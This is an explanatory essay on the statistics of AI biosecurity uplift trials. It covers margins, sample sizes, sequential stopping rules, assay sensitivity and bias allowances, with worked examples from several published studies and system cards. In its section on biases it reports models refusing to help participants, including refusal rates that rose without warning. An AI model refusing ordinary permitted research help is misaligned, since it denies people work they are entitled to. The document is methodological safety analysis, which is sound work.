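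Several small studies are best combined in a meta-analysis, which averages their estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones, or in a hierarchical model. Suppose five trials each found a risk ratio of exactly 1, and each estimate was as imprecise as the one for Active Site's primary outcome. The upper bound at the 5 percent level would be 2.9 for each trial alone and 1.6 for all five combined.

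A pooled estimate can still hide differences between models, as RAND's did, and it can leave out unpublished studies. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees, and three of them were never expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

### How many people a study needs

The sample sizes here are for an equivalence test with a 90 percent chance of passing if the model makes no difference. They use a one-sided 5 percent level and the normal approximation. If p is the success rate without AI, the number of people in each group is:

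- for a margin of M on the risk difference: 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / M²
- for a margin of R on the risk ratio: 8.56 × 2(1 − p) / [p × (ln R)²]

The constant 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)², where 1.645 sets the 5 percent level and 1.282 the 90 percent power.

| Success rate without AI | People per group to exclude a 5-point rise | To exclude a doubling | To exclude a 1.5-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 390 | 560 | 1,630 |
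| 20 percent | 1,100 | 140 | 420 |
| 50 percent | 1,710 | (would mean 100 percent success) | 105 |

Testing at the stricter 2.5 percent level would add about 23 percent to every figure.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of people. Excluding a 1.5-fold rise takes 1,630 people per group if 6 percent complete the task, but only 105 per group if half do. This is because most of the information on the ratio scale comes from successes, and a hard task produces few of them. When success is rare, excluding a doubling takes roughly 35 successes in each group, and excluding a 1.5-fold rise takes about 100. Active Site's primary outcome had four successes in one group and five in the other.

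The pattern reverses when the margin is a difference in success rates. Success counts vary less when nearly everyone fails, so a hard task makes it easier to exclude a rise of 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin's scale before they choose the task.

If AI had made no difference, a trial like Active Site's, with 153 people and a 6.6 percent success rate, could have reliably excluded only a rise of at least sixfold, or 12 percentage points. For Active Site's cell culture task, where 55 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, a trial of the same size could have excluded a 1.5-fold rise, but only a difference of at least 24 points. Cell culture was also the task for which the pilot simulations assumed an accurate success rate, 53 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilots to estimate success rates realistically, or more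 time for participants to finish. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended scoring the parts of a long task separately, which preserves information when few people complete all of it.

The sample sizes in the table are too small if AI helps slightly, because a larger benefit is then harder to rule out. If AI truly raises a 6 percent success rate by a factor of 1.2, excluding a doubling takes about 940 people per group instead of 560, and excluding a 1.5-fold rise takes about 4,900 instead of 1,630. A team that expects a small benefit should include it in the sample size calculation.

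Pawel and colleagues note that showing the absence of an effect typically takes a larger sample than showing its presence. In uplift studies, this is mainly because the margin is usually smaller than the effect researchers hope to find. Active Site recruited enough people to detect a rise of 21.6 points, and with the success rates it expected, the same number could have excluded a rise of about 19 points. But a margin of 5 points is less than a quarter of 21.6, and the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

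Studies that compare scores need the same kind of planning. With scores as variable as RAND's, a study would need about 15 teams per group to exclude an uplift of 1 point with 90 percent power, and about 55 to exclude half a point. RAND's study excluded 1 point with 12 teams, partly by luck.

Showing that uplift is exactly zero takes many more participants. Suppose again that 6 percent of people succeed without AI, that the model makes no difference, and that the alternative is a positive uplift with a scale of ln 2. With about 520 people per group, BF01 has a 50 percent chance of reaching 3. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 9,600 per group, because BF01 grows slowly when the null hypothesis is true, and a modest random difference in favor of AI can cancel that growth. A team with 560 people per group would do better to test whether uplift is less than a doubling.

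### Stopping early

In a sequential design, researchers analyze the data as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This can save time and money, but a study that stops at the first clear answer is more likely to stop on a fluke.

Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, uses coin flips to demonstrate the problem, counting a coin as fair if its rate of heads is between 45 and 55 percent. In one run, chosen to illustrate the point, the 95 percent credible interval lay entirely outside that range after 126 flips ("unfair"), overlapped its edge after 598 ("undecided"), and lay entirely inside it after 804 ("fair").

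Kazin then compared three stopping rules on a fair coin:

| Stop when | Wrong verdicts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The interval gives a clear verdict | 6 percent | Few |
| The interval is narrow enough (8 percentage points) | None | 62 percent |
| Both conditions hold | None | 2 percent |

The combined rule needed only about 5 percent more flips than the precision rule in the median case, but that result is for a fair coin, which is in the middle of the acceptable range. If a model's true uplift were exactly at the margin, a team that kept recruiting until it got a clear result would declare the model safe about half the time. Sequential uplift studies therefore need a maximum sample size and a stricter standard at each analysis.

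Many sequential designs stop at a preset Bayes factor, for example when BF01 rises above 10 or falls below 1/10. In *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, Pawel and Held (2026) simulate a study of a real effect in which BF01 passes 3 after about 20 observations, wrongly favoring no effect. By about 50 observations the evidence has reversed, and BF01 soon falls below 1/10. If a team using a threshold of 3 had checked the data after 20 observations, it would have stopped with the wrong answer.

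Bayes factors offer some protection against false alarms from repeated looks. If uplift is exactly zero, the probability that BF01 ever falls below 1/10 is at most 10 percent, however often the researchers check. There is no such limit on false reassurance from a Bayes factor comparing "below the margin" with "above the margin". Pawel and Held explain that a Bayes factor rule for directional hypotheses is equivalent to a rule based on posterior probability, and that enough looks at a posterior probability will almost certainly produce a wrong rejection. A developer that kept recruiting participants until its model looked safe could eventually clear a model whose uplift was at the margin.

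Even a few looks at the data raise the error rate quickly. If a team applies an equivalence test at the 5 percent level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true uplift is at the equivalence margin is about 8 percent. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 13 percent. Standard group sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis*, a 2021 paper, notes that Bayes factor stopping rules also need stricter thresholds than a fixed-size study to control long-run error rates. Pawel and Held's free software, bfpwr, calculates a design's probability of misleading evidence and its expected sample size before the study starts.

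Sequential designs suit short written tasks like OpenAI's better than long laboratory trials. Active Site's participants all worked during the same eight weeks, so there was no later group to cancel. Running the trial in successive groups would have allowed early stopping, but each group would have used newer models than the last.

### What a larger trial would cost

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 560 people per group would cost about $14 million, and one with 1,630 per group about $40 million. The actual costs would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed, according to Righetti's post for METR. But the smaller trial's 1,120 participants would need about 175,000 hours of laboratory time if each attended 39 four-hour sessions.

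Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a greater obstacle than a shortage of money, since the trial took four people more than a year. He compares its cost with that of two biology benchmarks, which he estimates cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time is also a constraint, as four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every release.

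He also says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can choose among the models, as in Active Site's trial. Estimating each model's uplift separately would require a separate, large enough group for each model. On a limited budget, testing one set of models on a moderately difficult task is usually better than dividing the same people among several groups.

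### What a report of a null result should contain

Readers can judge a null result for themselves if the report includes a few items, most of which cost almost nothing to provide.

- The margin, with the reason for choosing it, whether it is a ratio or a difference, and proof that the researchers registered it before seeing the data. If they did not set one in advance, they should say so and emphasize the upper bound.
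- The estimate and its interval for every main outcome, including those that were not significant.
- The prior, for any Bayesian result, along with the probability of exceeding the margin before and after the data. For a Bayes factor, this includes the full alternative hypothesis and any assumption about the success rate without AI.
- A sensitivity analysis. Pawel and colleagues recommend plotting the equivalence test's p-value against a range of margins, and the Bayes factor against a range of priors. They also advise against treating p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as different verdicts.
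- The planned sample size and the assumptions behind it, the stopping rule, and the number of times anyone analyzed the data before the end.
- Enough detail about the task to interpret the score. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports on their models often do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length.
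- The data and code. Security may be a good reason to withhold participants' answers, but it is rarely a reason to withhold their scores. Hong and colleagues published their registration, analysis plan and code. RAND published its 12 plans' scores without publishing the plans.

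## Whether a small effect in a study means a small effect outside it

A bound applies only to the people, models, tasks and time limits tested, even when researchers publish every score. Active Site's pooled result makes a ratio above 2.6 unlikely for novices who use mid-2025 models in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. It sets no limit for a trained microbiologist, a 2026 model or a person with a year to practice. Confidence and credible intervals account only for chance, so testing ten times as many novices would narrow the interval for similar novices but provide no information about anyone else.

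One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that no study is possible without restricting the routes an attacker might take. Finding no uplift on one route therefore does not rule out uplift on others. The same researcher thought people often confuse how well users handle AI now with how well they will handle it a few years after a model's release. A trial measures users' current skill, even though safety decisions usually depend on their later skill.

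### Whether the study could have found an effect

Drug researchers have a related problem. A trial can fail to show that a drug works because the drug does not work, or because no drug would have shown a benefit in that trial. The patients may have been only mildly ill, for example, or may have skipped their pills. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Researchers can test for it by adding a third group that takes a drug already known to work. This is common in depression research, where established drugs often fail to beat a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the null result is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, researchers can learn little about either drug from the trial.

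An uplift study could add a group that gets help that should work, such as an experienced biologist on call. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site had no such group. If novices with a biologist on call had also failed at Active Site's core tasks, then probably no advice could have helped enough in eight weeks. The extra group could be small because the expected effect is large. If expert help raised the success rate from 7 to 40 percent, about 20 people would be enough to detect the increase with 80 percent power.

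The Los Alamos pilot study had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that people with only the internet could mostly complete it, which left AI little room to help. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The internet-only group's final count is uncertain too, because the paper describes one more success on the second attempt, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three.

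The team recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works only if AI enables a fair number of people to succeed. Otherwise, both groups fail and the study has a floor effect.

### Studies that did find uplift

When a study lacks a third group, results from similar studies can provide a rough check. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had non-science backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

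Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent with AI, so they were about 3.4 times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, a long virology problem, people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. This null result is more informative than most because the same study found a large gain on another coding task (0.78 with AI, 0.17 without). But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which could also explain the null result.

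Anthropic has found uplift among experts. Its 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted critical failures, any one of which would probably make it unworkable. The table compares this trial with two earlier ones. The internet-only scores are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

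| Model | Score with the model | Internet-only score | Uplift | Critical failures with the model, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 times | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 times | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal, and it counted 1.97 as below that threshold. With only 10 people using the model and 11 working without it, the true uplift could easily have been above 2. Anthropic had been more careful in its earlier planning trial, when it declined to clear Opus 4 because the uplift was too close to the limit.

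The time limit also affected the ratio. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial, which probably explains why the internet-only group did better in the Opus 4.5 trial. Compared with the earlier internet-only group, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to compare people who had the same amount of time, but the same model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on how much time the comparison group has.

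Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar trial, in which 12 people used that model, 10 used Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 used only the internet. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group.

The standard for concern had changed by then. In the Opus 4.5 card, an average below 4.5 critical failures would also have been an important signal, and Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met that standard. The newer card sets the limit at 1.8. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, and it used the newer trial to assess help with known weapons, for which it already had safeguards. But the change makes it harder to tell from the verdicts alone how much the models have improved.

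### What could explain the different results

Active Site and Zhang and colleagues both studied novices and used leading models from about mid-2025, so neither the models nor the participants' lack of biological training is likely to be the main reason their results differ. The tasks are a more likely explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

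Some of the contrast comes from the choice of scale. Zhang's novices gained about 12 percentage points from a very low starting point, so the ratio was large. Active Site's novices gained 13.5 points on cell culture, but the ratio was only 1.25 because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at that task.

Poor advice also contributed to Active Site's result. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis found that 31 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for assembling DNA were, in their last attempt, still using an approach that could not work. Choosing an approach required only computer analysis, so many of these failures began before the work required manual skill. The models were much less reliable when participants wrote poor prompts, which may be why novices got less from them in the laboratory than on Zhang's well-defined problems.

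### The likely direction of each bias

**Refusals** make a model less useful, which pushes the estimated effect toward zero. This biases a result such as RAND's for LLM A only if someone applies it to people with an unrestricted version of the model. Anthropic's expert trials avoided the problem by using versions without safeguards. Refusal rates can also change without warning. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a public model was refusing far more often than it had when the team began designing its experiment.

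**Floor effects** also push differences toward zero. In the Mythos Preview trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol. If Anthropic had counted only complete protocols, every group would have had a success rate of zero and the result would have been null. Anthropic found a difference because it used a 96-point scale that gave partial credit. When the effect is expressed as a ratio, a low success rate mainly makes the estimate imprecise and does not necessarily make it too small.

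**When participants use the model poorly**, a study underestimates what more practiced people could achieve. In his post for METR, Righetti reports that 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices who used them, for example by 0.49 to 0.25 on a molecular biology test. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person new to AI might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it.

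A small study by Kevin Esvelt, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), shows how much a model's performance can depend on its user. Graduate-trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of a biological threat that was not yet public. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two had only web search, and the groups did not differ significantly. With two people in the comparison group, this result gives almost no information about the size of the uplift. But the same model reasoned correctly about the threat when someone who already understood it wrote the prompts.

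Leaving out expert users could bias an estimate in either direction. Experts already know more, so they may have less to gain. But they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and they start closer to success, so a modest improvement may matter more. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more than students, although the experts had a version of GPT-4 that refused less. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview tended to find it most helpful in areas they knew least about. A bound for novices should not be applied to experts, and Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because there are fewer people to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

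Other biases make uplift look larger. Participants know whether they have AI, and those who have it may try harder because they expect to do well. Most of Zhang's participants on the written tasks were hourly staff with no reward for good answers, so those without AI may have put in less effort than a determined attacker would. In Active Site's trial, the internet-only group could read online forums but could not post questions. An attacker without AI could ask strangers for help, so the trial may have underestimated what people can do without AI.

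Righetti thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Biases toward zero deserve more attention when the result is null, because they can make real uplift look negligible.

### How a null result ages

A null result becomes less relevant as models improve. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, expert virologists scored about 22 percent and Zhang's novices with AI scored 28 percent. The best model in the test's original 2025 paper scored 44 percent working alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48 percent later that year. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice who copied such a model's answers would score about twice as high as Zhang's novices did.

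Test scores do not translate directly into laboratory success, but the reanalysis of Active Site's trial gives a more direct indication. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025. Of the 29 people with a workable approach to assembling DNA, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, raising the AI group's success rate from 16 to 32 percent and the risk ratio from 0.85 to about 1.75.

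This probably overestimates what better advice could do, because the 29 people who got that far may have been more capable than the rest. It also assumes the internet-only group's results stay the same. Still, better advice at one computational step could plausibly turn a slightly negative result into a substantial uplift on that task.

There appears to be no published repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and newer null results are not always more informative. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using one of two models, Beam or Kimi K3. It calls the result not statistically significant and mentions a small sample and an outlier, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

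That conclusion does not follow, because the trial could not measure uplift. Participants could use only their assigned model, and there was no internet-only group. Two equally dangerous models would also show no difference. The trial might help decide whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available, but for that the report needs an upper bound on the difference between the two models.

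Anthropic now argues for its models' safety differently. The 2024 studies emphasized the lack of a significant difference between groups. The Mythos Preview card accepts that the model helps people, but points out that their protocols still contain critical failures. This argument is more useful because readers can see how far the protocols are from having no critical failures. It also becomes weaker as the number of failures falls, and that number fell from 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that even a perfect written protocol would not guarantee success in the laboratory.

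Judgments about novel weapons are becoming harder. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

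MCNAIR's outside review of the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures when people tested it, including poor strategic judgment and poorly calibrated technical advice. Such evidence can go out of date with the next model, and replacing it takes skilled people's time.

How long a null result must remain valid depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. Righetti's proposal for regular trials assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift. A developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so the bound has to cover what people will be able to do with the model after years of practice and with tools that do not yet exist.

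### Adding an allowance for bias

Researchers can include these concerns in a bound by estimating how much larger or smaller the uplift might be outside the study. If uplift is measured as a ratio, this difference is a factor that multiplies the study's ratio. Researchers choose a most likely value for the factor and a range around it, then combine that uncertainty with the study's own.

Active Site's pooled estimate can serve as an example. Suppose an analyst thinks that newer models and more practiced users would probably multiply the ratio by 1.25, and is 95 percent sure that the factor is between half and twice that (0.63 to 2.5). If the two sources of uncertainty are independent and roughly normal on the log scale, the calculation is:

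1. The study's log ratio has a median of 0.331 and a standard deviation of 0.323. Its upper bound at the 5 percent level is 0.331 + 1.645 × 0.323 = 0.862, or a ratio of 2.4.
2. The logarithm of the bias factor has a median of ln 1.25 = 0.223 and a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.354.
3. The medians add up to 0.554. The combined standard deviation is √(0.323² + 0.354²) = 0.479.
4. The new upper bound is 0.554 + 1.645 × 0.479 = 1.342, or a ratio of 3.8.

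The probability that AI at least doubles the success rate on a typical task rises from 13 to 39 percent. Much of the change comes from uncertainty about the bias rather than from the assumption that uplift is larger outside the study. If the analyst had no view about the direction of the bias and used a most likely factor of 1, the upper bound would still rise to 3.1.

The allowance is a judgment, and a developer could choose a small one to keep the bound below its margin. Someone independent should therefore set both the allowance and the margin before the results are known. Readers who distrust the chosen allowance can instead calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. With a margin of 3, Active Site's original bound of 2.4 passes, but it would fail if uplift were more than about 27 percent higher outside the study than in it.

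A larger study cannot remove this uncertainty. Even if a trial had unlimited participants and found a ratio of exactly 1, the same allowance for bias would leave the upper bound at 2.2, so the trial could not rule out a doubling. Lowering the bound below 2.2 would require evidence about the bias, for example from a trial that compares new users with practiced ones or tests an older model alongside a current one.
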